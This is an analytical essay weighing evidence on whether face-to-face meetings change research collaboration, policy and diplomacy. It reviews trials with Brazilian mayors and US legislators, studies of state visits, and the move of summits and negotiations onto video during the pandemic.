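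A travel grant adds a trip only if the recipient would otherwise have stayed at home, which is a reason to favour applicants with little other travel money. The Southwest results also suggest looking for able young researchers who have few suitable partners nearby. The estimated effect was almost twice as large in poorly funded departments as elsewhere, although that difference could be due to chance.

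Cheaper fares had no detectable effect on pairs of chemists that included a woman. Catalini and colleagues suggest that women may have had less freedom to travel. Only a tenth of the chemists were women, so the evidence is limited, but it fits the large rise in women's attendance when some conferences moved online. Paying for childcare may help some researchers more than paying for flights.

### Where to hold a meeting

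The choice of venue determines everyone's travel costs. Minimising total travel distance tends to favour the large research centres where most participants live, but people there often already have good connections. The Chinese rail results suggest giving more weight to researchers in smaller places, for instance by choosing a city they can reach by train within three hours.

Ploszaj also found that the benefit of an international airport was strongest within 50 miles and undetectable beyond 150 miles. This is a reason to avoid venues that need a long onward journey. Organizers of the Gordon conferences still choose remote sites, and no study has measured whether the extra contact there outweighs the loss of people who stay away.

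Organisers should find out which passports their intended participants hold before they book a venue. *The unexpected factor holding back research and innovation* (World Economic Forum, 2016) describes a 2015 survey of 232 researchers, in which those from developing countries saw visa rules as a major obstacle to professional travel. If no country admits everyone easily, a recurring meeting can move between countries so that the same people are not shut out every year.

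## Trials in which officials met researchers or lobbyists

Cheaper travel and well-chosen groups can lead to more joint research, but research changes policy only if an official learns about it and acts on it. Several teams have tested these steps by choosing at random which mayors or legislators to contact. Informing an official is much easier than changing a policy, and many trials measured an outcome between the two, such as whether a legislator posted a message of support online.

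### A session for Brazilian mayors

Every four years, Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities holds a convention for mayors who are about to start a term. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, describe an experiment at the 2016 convention. They randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors who were already coming, all from towns of 5,000 to 100,000 people, and invited them to a session on raising local tax revenue. For half an hour, a local instructor presented studies in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes. She then took questions for 15 minutes and gave out a printed summary.

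About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which towns had been invited phoned tax officials and mayors to ask whether the town sent reminders. They reached someone in 81% of the towns. In the uninvited group, 32% of towns sent reminders. Attending raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21. The session probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

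An invitation had a smaller effect, about four points, because most invited mayors did not come. Some 334 mayors attended, so the session led roughly 34 towns to adopt reminders, or one for every ten mayors who attended. This estimate may be slightly too high, because Hjort and colleagues later emailed a link to the summary to invited mayors who had stayed away. Few clicked on it, but some who did may have adopted reminders as a result.

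According to Hjort and colleagues, the session's main demand was on the mayors' time. Mayors who attended gave up networking or another session, such as one on municipal budgets. At 45 minutes each, they spent about seven and a half hours in total for every town that adopted reminders. That is very little time, but it excludes travel, because the mayors in both groups had already come to Brasília. The result supports adding a research session to an existing convention, but does not show that a convention is worth the airfares. The trial also compared a session with no session, so it does not show whether an email or a video call would have worked as well.

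A second experiment by the same team suggests that officials can learn from research without a presenter. At other conferences of the confederation, 764 municipal officials used a tablet to estimate how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own town. They could then give up lottery tickets, worth about $36 on average, to see the result of a real trial. Those who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter did not change theirs. Officials who became more optimistic were willing to pay more for advice on setting up such a programme.

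The tablet experiment measured beliefs only minutes after the reading, so it cannot show that reading would have changed policy. But it suggests that the convention helped mainly by getting busy mayors to spend 45 minutes on the subject. A video call might do the same if mayors turned up and kept listening.

It is also unclear how much the research itself mattered. Perhaps the mayors only needed to hear that reminder letters existed, or that people from well-known universities recommended them. About a third of the uninvited towns already used reminders, so the idea was not new. A mayor's attendance also brought the town's estimates of the letters' effect closer to the figure presented at the session, even among tax officials, who had presumably heard the figure from the mayor. This fits the view that the evidence changed minds, but Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without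 the evidence might have worked equally well. They also could not observe whether the letters brought in more tax.

### A restaurant or an office

In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) compared two settings for meeting legislators in person. Working with a lobbying firm, they randomly divided the members of California's state legislature into three groups. The firm asked to meet one group, or their staff, in a local restaurant and another group in their offices, and did not contact the third. In both settings, the lobbyist asked for support for a state policy and a post about it on the legislator's social media.

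*When lobbyists and legislators socialize* (Good Authority) reports that the restaurant group expressed support over 25 percentage points more often than either of the other groups. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) cites the same trial as finding an effect of 12 points. Both figures could be right if 12 points is the effect of asking for a restaurant meeting and 25 is the effect of having one, in which case about half the requests would have succeeded. California has 120 state legislators, so each group had about 40 members, and 12 points amounts to only about five people.

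Grose and colleagues suggest that people are more relaxed and face fewer interruptions away from the office, and that giving up time for a meal signals that the request matters. The trial changed all of these at once, so it cannot show which was responsible. Being in the same room cannot by itself explain the difference, because the office meetings were face to face too.

The restaurant meetings were most effective with legislators whose views were already close to the interest group's, and least effective with those who disagreed. The lobbyist seems mostly to have prompted allies to speak up, which can help a campaign but is different from changing opponents' minds or passing a law.

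### The same briefing from two people

Camp and colleagues ran four trials with lobbyists in two other state legislatures and found no benefit in any of them. Only the first involved meeting in person. In it, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues visited legislators in a southern state and briefed them on randomly chosen bills. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators. The researchers then counted how often legislators publicly backed the bills by co-sponsoring them.

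The other three trials took place in a northern state and used email, and one also sent a copy by post. Lobbyists for colleges sent information about funding for higher education and asked legislators to tweet their support. The confidence intervals in the table come from the published standard errors.

| Who provided the information | Outcome | Comparison group | Informed group | Adjusted effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
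|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, in person | Co-sponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 | −5.3 to +2.9 |
| Legislative staff member, in person | Co-sponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 | −2.1 to +10.1 |
| College lobbyist, by email | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 | −4.1 to +1.3 |
| College lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 | −4.2 to +2.4 |
| Head of a college association, by email | Tweeting | 0% | 0% | 0 | not informative |

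The advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators and already had good relationships in the building, so poor access cannot explain his result. The interval rules out a gain as large as the one in California. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists and trust non-partisan staff more.

Their evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The staff member's lead of ten points shrinks to four after adjusting for his having, by chance, briefed more legislators on two popular bills. Both that four-point lead and the gap of about five points between him and the advocate are within the margin of error. But Camp and colleagues also cite a trial from the previous year in which briefings from the same staff member raised co-sponsorship by about five points, or 60%. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports three field experiments on staff briefings,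 cues and group discussions among legislators, and information affected legislators' positions in all three. It is reasonable to think that a trusted insider can influence legislators, even if the direct comparison with an outsider is inconclusive.

The email trials provide less evidence about lobbying than their number suggests. In two of them, the comparison group also received the request to tweet, so the groups differed only in whether they received a page of research. Hardly anyone tweeted in either group. Doubling a rate of 3% would have added only three percentage points, and the trials were too small to detect that reliably.

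Comparing these emails with the California restaurant meetings can't show whether meeting in person works better, because the states, lobbyists and policies all differed. Within California, where all three were the same, the office meetings did no better than no contact.

### Researchers paired with congressional offices

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme based at Pennsylvania State University, begins by asking congressional offices what they want to know, whereas lobbyists usually arrive with a request. The programme's staff then find researchers with relevant expertise, train them to avoid lobbying, and arrange meetings. The researchers may later write a briefing, testify, or comment on the wording of a bill.

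Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested this programme on child and family policy in the US Congress in 2019 and 2020. They randomly assigned 96 offices to either the programme or publicly available research materials. The first meeting with an office was often in person but could be remote, so the trial tested the whole programme, not face-to-face contact alone.

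Over six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research. About 23% more of the offices in the programme introduced at least one such bill than in the other group. This could mean either 23 percentage points more or a relative increase of 23%. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference is roughly eleven offices on the first reading and six on the second.

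The programme changed how offices wrote bills about children and families, as Crowley and colleagues had intended, but did not lead them to introduce more. Language about research could mean citing a study or calling for a new one, and a bill can do either without being good policy. Crowley and colleagues also surveyed staff, who placed 7% more value on research as a way of understanding issues but no more value on using it to decide on specific policies.

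The trial counted bills that members introduced, not laws that Congress passed. Crowley and Scott point out in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023) that federal bills on behavioural health were over three times as likely to become law if they referred to scientific evidence. Adding such references would not necessarily triple a bill's chances. Members with more staff and influence may write more careful bills and also be better at getting them passed. Large must-pass bills, such as budgets, also have more room to mention research.

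Pairing takes a fair amount of researchers' time. According to Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, about 30 researchers spent about 288 hours answering requests during a pilot with ten congressional offices, or about 29 hours per office, not counting the time of the staff who arranged the meetings. Researchers may also benefit. The congressional trial also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to standard training materials. Contact with policymakers fell in the comparison group but held up among those in the programme, who also became more likely to think it improved their own research.

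### Calls and emails that had an effect

Some trials found that entirely remote contact had effects. During the pandemic, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, emailed short research summaries to three-quarters of a group of about 4,000 state legislators on health committees, sending each recipient up to 75 emails in about a year. Those on the mailing list published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%).

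That is about one extra post for every four legislators. The researchers searched for phrases and did not check whether the posts used the research correctly. Each emailed summary also prompted about two substantial exchanges between its author and a legislator or staff member, including requests to meet. An organiser could use emails like these to find out which officials are interested before paying for anyone to travel.

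Messages from voters have changed how legislators vote. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by an American education campaign group, describes a trial in Michigan by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole. Constituents phoned randomly chosen legislators in support of a bill against bullying in schools. Receiving calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, and 65 calls had no more effect than 22. An earlier trial in New Hampshire found that emails from constituents influenced two important votes on smoke-free workplaces.

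These messages told legislators what voters wanted, which matters to anyone facing re-election, and did not need to explain any research. In another trial, which Camp and colleagues cite, phone calls from an interest group had no effect. The caller's identity seems to have mattered more than the means of communication.

### Why the results differ

The Brazilian trial tested a policy that was easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and offend few people, and a mayor can order them without winning a vote. A legislator who likes a bill still needs a majority of colleagues to agree, so the same change of mind has a much smaller effect on policy. Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly for their ease of adoption, and warn that expensive or controversial policies may be different. Rules for AI companies, for example, would be harder to adopt because they would cost more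 and be more controversial.

Even an official who can act alone may base a decision on more than the evidence. Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025), in *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, studied Japanese programmes that encourage people to walk more by linking exercise to charity. In a choice experiment, policymakers cared about other outcomes as well as the increase in steps. The choices were hypothetical, but they help explain why telling an official that a programme works may not be enough. Information changes a decision when lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, as it may have been for some of the mayors.

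Timing may explain part of the contrast between Congress and the state legislatures. The researchers in Congress could help while an office was still writing a bill. The lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' trials arrived after others had largely settled a bill's content, when a legislator could do little except back it or ignore it. An adviser who wants to influence a policy's details should probably seek a meeting before there is a draft, even though there will be no measurable result for months.

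Who delivers the message matters too, although the trials do not isolate this effect well. A confederation that mayors trusted hosted the Brazilian session, and the programme in Congress presented itself as neutral. Who asks for a meeting can also affect whether it happens. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment with requests to 191 congressional offices, in which people described as donors got a hearing more readily than ordinary constituents, according to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network. A convention may reduce this advantage, because the organiser decides who speaks.

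Much of the disagreement between these trials arises because they measured different outcomes. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, measured whether legislators engaged with the material that researchers sent them. A legislator can engage with such material, or write a supportive post, in a minute. Changing a vote is harder, and changing what a town does for the next two years is harder still. The Brazilian result is therefore more impressive than an effect of similar size in California, and finding no effect on tweets does not show that a lobbyist had no influence in private.

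### Meeting for years instead of minutes

The trials that tracked effects on people's behaviour involved far more contact. 50CAN describes an experiment in 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, where organisers tried to reduce the sale of alcohol to young people. Over two and a half years they held 1,518 one-to-one meetings, recruited residents and pressed local institutions to act. Police forces and alcohol sellers changed their practices, and drinking-related behaviour among 18- to 20-year-olds changed. In a later trial in five communities in the Cherokee Nation, the share of purchase attempts by young-looking buyers that succeeded fell by 18 percentage points.

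Crowley and Scott report on a programme that brought together local leaders from schools, police forces and parents' groups for about five years. Leaders in the programme were twice as likely as others to be able to identify a drug-prevention scheme backed by good evidence, and the programme reduced drug misuse among young people.

These campaigns also used presentations, news coverage and local committees, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from meeting. Randomly assigning only 15 or five communities can also leave large chance differences between them. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a single briefing is enough for a policy that many people must help carry out.

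### The missing comparison

None of these trials gave the same message to some officials in person and to others remotely, which is the comparison an organiser most needs. One reason may be the number of officials required. The Brazilian trial needed 1,818 mayors to just barely detect a four-point difference between invited and uninvited towns. If a video session were half as effective as one in person, the gap between the two would be only two points. Detecting it equally well would take four times as many mayors, or about 7,300, but Brazil has only 5,570 municipalities.

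Most of that difficulty comes from mayors who never turn up. A better design would ask mayors to sign up, then randomly assign those who do to a session in Brasília or a live video call at home. If nearly all of them took part, the gap would be about five points, and around 1,000 mayors would give the same precision. A third group could receive only the printed summary by email. The organisers would then need to wait a year or more and check which towns had sent the letters.

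## Leaders' summits, and negotiations that moved online

Presidents and prime ministers choose whom they meet and when, so researchers can't assign them to summits by lottery, as they did with the Brazilian mayors. Leaders often meet because a deal is close. Their officials have negotiated for months, and the leaders fly in to settle the last points and sign. Agreements will therefore tend to follow meetings even if the meetings contribute nothing.

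Leaders' meetings can look valuable even when they make no difference, if leaders meet mostly over disputes that are already close to settlement. Suppose there are 20 disputes between pairs of countries, ten close to settlement and ten far from it. The close ones have an 80% chance of ending in agreement and the distant ones 10%, whether or not the leaders meet. If leaders meet over eight of the close disputes and two of the distant ones, on average 66% of the disputes with a meeting will end in agreement, compared with 24% of those without one.

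Crises can instead bias the comparison against meetings. If leaders meet because war seems likely, many of their meetings will end in failure even if the talks did some good.

Most meetings are more routine. *State Visits and Leader Survival* (Malis and Smith, 2020) reports that recent American presidents spent about a third of their days in office visiting or hosting foreign leaders, mostly outside crises. From 1960 to 2013, presidents were more likely to meet leaders whose economies were growing and whose countries bought more American goods. They were less likely to meet leaders who faced unrest or an election that year. *A global game of diplomacy* (Malis and Smith, 2019) offers a reason for this pattern: a visit is worthwhile only if the host stays in power.

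### Can leaders read each other's intentions?

The main argument for summits is that leaders learn things in person that they could not learn from a letter or an ambassador's report. Theorists of international relations have usually looked for evidence of sincerity in costly signals, actions a deceiver would have too much to lose by taking, such as withdrawing troops. Hall and Yarhi-Milo, in *The Personal Touch*, argue that leaders also rely heavily on their personal impressions of each other to judge sincerity. This does not show that they judge it well.

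Holmes goes further and argues that meeting in person makes intentions clearer. He draws on the idea that the brain has a mirror system, which intuitively simulates what other people intend, as de Posch (2018) explains in a review of his book. But recognising that someone is about to pick up a glass is much easier than recognising that they plan to break a treaty.

Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler have also studied how leaders form personal bonds. In *Virtual Venues and International Negotiations*, Bjola and Coplen (2022) list the conditions that Holmes and Wheeler consider necessary in *Social bonding in diplomacy* (2019): being physically together, keeping outsiders away, concentrating on the same thing, and sharing a mood. A video call cannot meet the first condition and makes the second doubtful, since participants cannot be sure who else is listening.

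William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy* notes that sceptics reply that leaders lie, change their minds and lose office. Even a leader who judges her counterpart's intentions correctly learns only what he intends that day.

Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev are the best-known successful summits. They first met in Geneva in November 1985. Their second meeting, in Reykjavik in October 1986, broke up over Reagan's plans for missile defence. In December 1987, they signed a treaty in Washington to eliminate land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. *A New Paradigm for EU Diplomacy?* (Maurer and Wright, 2020) cites Holmes and Wheeler's view that the trust the two men built over repeated meetings was essential to ending the Cold War peacefully.

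Reagan was right to trust Gorbachev, but he had more evidence than his impressions. Gorbachev had strong economic reasons to cut military spending, whoever the American president was. He made a crucial concession between summits, in February 1987, when he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles depend on limits to missile defence. The Soviet Union also agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to admit American inspectors. An insincere leader would have been unlikely to make these concessions, and Reagan could have learned of them without leaving Washington, though the meetings may have helped him to believe Gorbachev sooner.

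Neville Chamberlain's meetings with Adolf Hitler are the standard example of summits that failed. The British prime minister flew to Germany three times in September 1938 to try to prevent a war over Czechoslovakia. After the first meeting, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. At the second, Hitler increased his demands. At the third, in Munich, Chamberlain agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. German troops occupied Prague less than six months later.

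Chamberlain plainly misread Hitler, but the misreading may not have caused the Munich agreement. Édouard Daladier, the French prime minister, trusted Hitler much less and signed it too. Neither Britain nor France felt ready for war. If Chamberlain had stayed in London and formed no impression of Hitler, he might still have accepted similar terms.

Two famous cases cannot show how often leaders read each other correctly. That would take records of what leaders expected of each other before and after many meetings, which researchers rarely have. *Microsociology of peace talks* points out that researchers who study mediation have to rely on interviews and on books by diplomats and politicians because the talks are confidential. The same is true of summits. Memoir writers know how events turned out, so they can easily remember their judgments as more accurate than they were. Chamberlain's letter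 is better evidence than most memoirs because he wrote it before he knew the outcome.

### State visits, exports and public opinion

Statistical studies avoid the problem of memory by measuring what happened after large numbers of visits. Nitsch (2007), in *State Visits and International Trade*, examined the travels of French, German and American heads of state between 1948 and 2003. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. In simplified form:

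log(exports) = a + b × log(economy 1 × economy 2) − c × log(distance) + v × visit + other factors + error

Here v is the extra trade associated with a visit, after allowing for the other terms in the equation. Nitsch found that a typical visit was associated with exports about 8% to 10% higher. *International Trade and Face-to-Face Diplomacy* reports a similar 8% for French exports, based on more than 13,000 visits by French officials abroad and by foreign officials to France between 1977 and 2007. It suggests that visits reduce the costs of enforcing contracts, finding information and trading in insecure places.

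That explanation is plausible, but trade deals can also cause visits. Malis and Smith describe how the British government advised the Queen in 1978 that a state visit was a mandatory part of an arms deal with Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator. In a statistical model, the exports would look like a result of the visit when they were actually the reason for it. A sample of 13,000 visits makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. Higher French exports also do not necessarily mean more trade overall, because a French company may have won a contract that would otherwise have gone to a German one.

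The evidence on public opinion is much stronger. Between 2008 and 2018, the polling company Gallup interviewed people in 38 countries around the time of 86 visits by leaders of nine major countries. Gallup had not planned its surveys around the visits, so chance largely determined who answered just before a leader arrived and who answered just after. Approval of the visiting leader rose by 2.3 percentage points in a comparison of about 32,000 people interviewed within five days of a visit's first day. The gain lasted about 20 days.

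Approval did not rise after the 17 visits with no sign of media coverage of public events. The benefit seems to come from public appearances that the media cover, not from leaders' private talks. The sample excludes leaders who came only for a multilateral meeting such as the G20. A friendlier public might make it easier for a host government to cooperate, but the surveys did not measure what governments did next.

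### Visits and staying in power

Malis and Smith looked at whether the host benefits. They followed 1,156 leaders from 1960 to 2013 and found that a meeting with the American president was associated with a 51% to 70% lower risk of losing office. They argue that a president would not waste time on a leader who is about to lose office. When he visits, the leader's domestic rivals infer that he has good information about the leader's strength, and some decide not to attempt a challenge.

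If presidents choose to meet leaders who are likely to survive, though, those leaders will last longer whether or not the visit deters anyone. Malis and Smith adjusted for economic growth, unrest, elections, aid and many other factors, but could not adjust for what the president knew privately. They argue that selection alone cannot explain why the link between visits and survival is stronger in countries with unrest, where survival should be hardest to predict. But a president might visit a shaky government only when his intelligence services are unusually confident that it will last, which would make selection strongest in those countries.

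The main analysis may also exaggerate the effect because it appears to compare visits and removals within the same calendar year. A leader who lost office in March had at most three months to meet the president, while one who survived had twelve. If removals were spread evenly over the year, leaders who fell would have had half as much time on average, and so about half as many visits, even if visits had no effect on survival. This could account for much of the estimated benefit.

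Leaders evidently value visits, because they make concessions to get them. Malis and Smith (2024) model this kind of bargain in *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy*. According to them, Barack Obama received Gabon's president at the White House in return for Gabon's important 2011 vote at the United Nations for military intervention in Libya. More generally, countries voted slightly more like the United States after a meeting and bought about 3% to 6% more American goods. A visit provides a public display of support, which would be hard to provide by video call and does not require either leader to understand the other any better.

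None of these studies measured whether leaders judged each other more accurately after meeting or reached agreements they would otherwise have missed. *Leader Similarity and International Sanctions* (April 2026) says there is comparatively little statistical evidence that leaders matter in international politics.

The pandemic could provide a better test. Some leaders had scheduled visits for February 2020 and others for April, and only the first group could travel. If the timing was close to random, a difference-in-differences comparison of the two groups' later trade, votes and agreements would avoid much of the selection problem. It would still have to account for the pandemic hitting some countries harder than others.

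### Scoring the promises of the G7 and G20

The G7 and G20 are groups of large economies whose leaders meet every year and publish long lists of promises. Research groups based at the University of Toronto choose some of these promises and check what each member did about them before the next summit. A member scores +1 for keeping a promise fully or almost fully, 0 for partly keeping it, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The researchers can convert the average to a percentage:

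compliance = 100 × (average score + 1) / 2

Suppose four of the seven G7 countries keep a promise (+1 each), two partly keep it (0 each), and one ignores it (−1). The average is 3/7, or about 0.43, which converts to a compliance score of 71%. If every country had only partly kept the promise, the score would be 50%.

These scores are useful for holding governments to account, but they are weak evidence of what a summit caused. A government can score +1 without changing its plans by promising something already in its budget. Negotiators can also raise the score by agreeing on easier or vaguer promises. A summit with a low score may still have had a large effect. If governments agree at a summit to attempt something difficult and most of them get halfway, they will score around 50% despite doing far more than they would have done without the summit.

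Researchers could estimate what a summit added by comparing members with similar countries outside the group, before and after a promise. They could also compare the promised measures with ones that nearly made it into the final text but were dropped for reasons unrelated to their chances of being carried out, such as a dispute over another paragraph. If governments carried out the dropped measures as often as the promised ones, the promise itself probably made little difference.

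### The G20 by video

G20 leaders held their first summit of the pandemic by video on 26 March 2020 and announced that they were injecting more than $5 trillion into the world economy. That figure added up national measures, many of which governments had already announced, so the meeting deserves little credit for most of the money.

Three weeks later, G20 finance ministers, also meeting by video, made a decision that did need joint agreement. They allowed the poorest countries to suspend repayments on loans from G20 governments. In November, the leaders' regular summit, which Saudi Arabia hosted online, endorsed a common framework for restructuring these countries' debts. Governments can evidently agree on new policies by video, at least when the need is urgent. But the emergency that stopped them from travelling also gave them a strong reason to compromise, so these decisions are a poor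 guide to what video would achieve in a year without one.

Harder negotiations took longer. More than 130 countries had planned to agree on new rules for taxing multinational companies by the end of 2020, but in October they extended the deadline to the middle of 2021. The breakthrough came in June 2021, when the G7's finance ministers met in London and backed a minimum tax rate of at least 15%. Meeting in person may have helped, but a change of US administration could explain both the delay and the breakthrough. The United States had called for a pause in the talks in June 2020, and a new administration that wanted a deal took office in January 2021.

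Some researchers worry more about what a summit loses without dinners, private walks or handshakes. Bjola and Coplen cite a 2020 article by Tristen Naylor, who argued that going online "hollows" summits by removing their symbolism and personal contact, but they describe such early articles as mostly speculative. The claim would be hard to test using communiqués, since officials draft much of the text beforehand whatever the format.

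### Bargaining in Brussels

The European Union provides more evidence because its governments negotiate all year. The Council of the EU, where national governments agree on laws and policies, typically holds about 143 meetings of ministers and 200 of ambassadors a year. In mid-March 2020, it replaced most of these with informal video calls followed by written votes. Ministers held 67 such calls in three months, according to Maurer and Wright.

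The EU kept working, and in April its finance ministers agreed by video on a package of up to €540 billion to support workers, businesses and governments. But a typical EU law takes around 18 months from proposal to adoption, so most of the laws that ministers approved that spring had already been discussed at many in-person meetings. Maurer and Wright expected video to cause more problems when the subject was new, especially if the national experts did not know one another, but three months was too short to test this.

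Governments' most senior ambassadors kept meeting in person, at a distance from one another, and the ambassadors who handle foreign and security policy stopped for only seven weeks. Maurer and Wright take this as a sign that governments did not consider video an adequate substitute. Secrecy may be part of the reason, because discussing sanctions or military missions over an ordinary video link is risky. Foreign ministers stopped issuing formal joint conclusions after 16 March and left the EU's foreign policy chief to summarise their discussions at press conferences.

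In July, EU leaders met in Brussels and, after more than four days, agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund and a seven-year budget. Maurer and Wright say the leaders arguably succeeded only because they were in the same room. Meeting in person may have been necessary, but it was not enough, since the leaders had also met in person in February and failed to agree on the same budget. By July, Europe was in a deep recession, the old budget had only months left to run, and Germany had joined France in supporting joint borrowing, a position they announced at a video press conference in May.

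Britain's talks with the EU about their future relationship followed a similar course. The negotiators held the first round in person and the next three by video, and had few tangible results after all four. Michel Barnier, the EU's chief negotiator, complained in April that some 40 video calls in a week had not matched the quality of talks in person. But negotiators rarely make big concessions early. The two sides resumed meeting in person in the summer and still did not reach an agreement until 24 December, a week before Britain's transition period ended, so the deadline probably mattered more than the format.

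### Climate talks without decisions

Climate negotiators from almost every country meet in Bonn most years to prepare for the annual UN climate conference. The 2020 session did not take place. The next one ran for three weeks from 31 May 2021, a week longer than usual, and delegates negotiated over Microsoft Teams (Evans and Gabbatiss, 2021, *UN climate talks*).

The organisers had ruled out decisions in advance by making the talks informal, as the Taipei Times (2021) reported on the second day, so the lack of decisions does not show that the format failed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2021), a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks, counted more than 80 informal consultations on 22 agenda items. Each item ended with a written note that had no formal status. Some notes were close to the text of a decision, while others listed every option. The session therefore did some useful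 preparation, and the variation between the notes suggests that progress depended on the difficulty of the subject as well as the medium.

In November, governments met in person in Glasgow and finished the detailed rules of the Paris Agreement. These included rules for international carbon markets, which they had failed to settle in person in Madrid two years earlier. The online session may have helped by dealing with easier questions first. The United States had also rejoined the agreement in the meantime, and after a year's delay the host government was under great pressure to produce a result.

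People involved in preparing for Cop26 thought video had held the preparations back. Nick Mabey, who advised the British hosts, said it had made countries slower to build trust with each other, according to The National's *Zoom diplomacy slowing climate progress in build up to Cop26* (2021). His view carries some weight because he followed the talks closely, but he could not observe how quickly trust would have grown without video.

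Poor connections were a more concrete problem. The International Institute for Environment and Development, a research organisation, surveyed the 46 least developed countries in November 2020, and more than half replied. Of these, 90% said that poor internet access affected their ability to take part, according to the institute's *Challenges for climate diplomacy during a pandemic*. Online sessions can therefore save poor countries travel costs but leave them with less influence, because a delegate whose sound keeps failing cannot object to a paragraph in time.

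Other environmental talks took some decisions online in 2020, but IISD, which publishes *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, found that these came mostly from smaller bodies concerned with carrying out existing agreements. *Pathways of scientific input into intergovernmental negotiations* reports that online workshops on a new treaty for the high seas drew more than 100 people in 2021, compared with 80 or 90 at most in person. Attendance overstates participation, however. In *Conference Diplomacy in the Era of COVID*, Pipart and Earsom cite research on the same treaty which found that only a limited number of states spoke regularly and that the discussions were mainly in English.

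Better Climate Governance (2021) suggests using video between sessions so that negotiators who already know and trust each other have more time for contentious subjects. This seems sensible and fits the experience in Brussels, where laws that had been under discussion for months were the least likely to suffer from the move online.

### Peace talks for Syria and Yemen

Peace talks are a harder test, because the two sides may have spent years killing each other's people. Bramsen and Hagemann interviewed mediators and parties to the talks on Syria and Yemen after the talks moved online in 2020. They use "approachment" for moments when opponents begin to lean towards each other, even briefly, and argue that video loses much of what makes such moments possible. One interviewee described a "sense of peace" that let her tell where the other side was coming from, where a conversation was going,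 and whether somebody was about to disrupt it.

Video had advantages too. Mediators could hold meetings more often and include people who could not travel. In an interview with Lund University, Bramsen and Hagemann said that several women got more time to speak online, because mediators had to allocate speaking turns and men could not dominate the room with their body language. Confidentiality was a serious worry in general, but the difference was small for several Syrians, who felt watched at physical meetings too.

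The results of the talks are hard to interpret. In Yemen, the UN's envoy spent much of 2020 trying to negotiate a nationwide ceasefire remotely, without success. That September, the government and the Houthi rebels met in Switzerland and agreed to release more than 1,000 prisoners. But a prisoner exchange is much easier to agree on than a ceasefire, because both sides gain at once and neither gives up territory. They had also already accepted the principle of an exchange at talks in Sweden in 2018.

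Talks on a new Syrian constitution stalled over the agenda in November 2019, months before the pandemic. Delegates met in person again in Geneva in August 2020 and still made little progress. The government and the rebels had little reason to compromise while they thought they could gain more by fighting, and better contact between negotiators would not change that.

Bramsen and Hagemann conclude that video cannot replace physical meetings in heated conflicts but can keep a process going between meetings. Their interviews are good evidence of what negotiators felt they had lost. It is less certain that the loss changed any outcome, because no comparable talks stayed in person.

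### Reading the room, and stalling

In late 2021, Bjola and Coplen surveyed 28 diplomats about negotiating by video. Eleven said they could not "read the room" online, 12 said they partly could and five said they fully could. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group rated the effectiveness of online meetings at 3.0 on average, the second at 3.5 and the third at 4.0. This fits the theory that seeing other people's reactions helps a negotiation. But the groups are small, and a diplomat who likes video may give favourable answers to both questions. The researchers also recruited through people they knew, and three-quarters of the respondents had taken part in at least 25 online negotiating sessions.

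The survey is more useful as a source of ideas about how bargaining changes. More than half of the diplomats thought video affected the use of coercive tactics such as threats and stalling. Some said delegations could now block a discussion by claiming technical problems. Other delegations might change a draft between calls, or settle something privately and present it as agreed while everyone else was confused. A few diplomats thought video made personal hostility less intense.

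Diplomats also disagreed about persuasion. Some found it easier to arrange a quick private call before or after a session, while others said that messages could not replace walking across the room to talk to another delegation. One woman found it harder to discover the other side's strong and weak points online. If she is right, negotiators have most reason to meet in person when they don't yet know what the others would accept.

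Despite these complaints, most of the diplomats did not expect governments to have to renegotiate online agreements in person. Eleven firmly rejected the idea, and nine thought it was possible. One said that even the most important resolution they had negotiated by video would not need reopening, though a more complex agreement might. In simulated business negotiations, which Bjola and Coplen also cite, the medium barely affected the outcome. This finding may not apply to governments, because participants in a simulation do not have to defend the result to a parliament, but it is a reason to doubt that every negotiation suffers by moving online.

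## Scientists' unofficial dialogues, from Pugwash to AI

A diplomat can rarely tell the other side that her own government's position is mistaken. In an unofficial dialogue, also called Track II, experts from rival countries meet without negotiating for their governments, so they can discuss ideas that no minister has approved. Experts who also advise ministers at home can then adopt an idea from the other country and persuade their own leaders to change policy.

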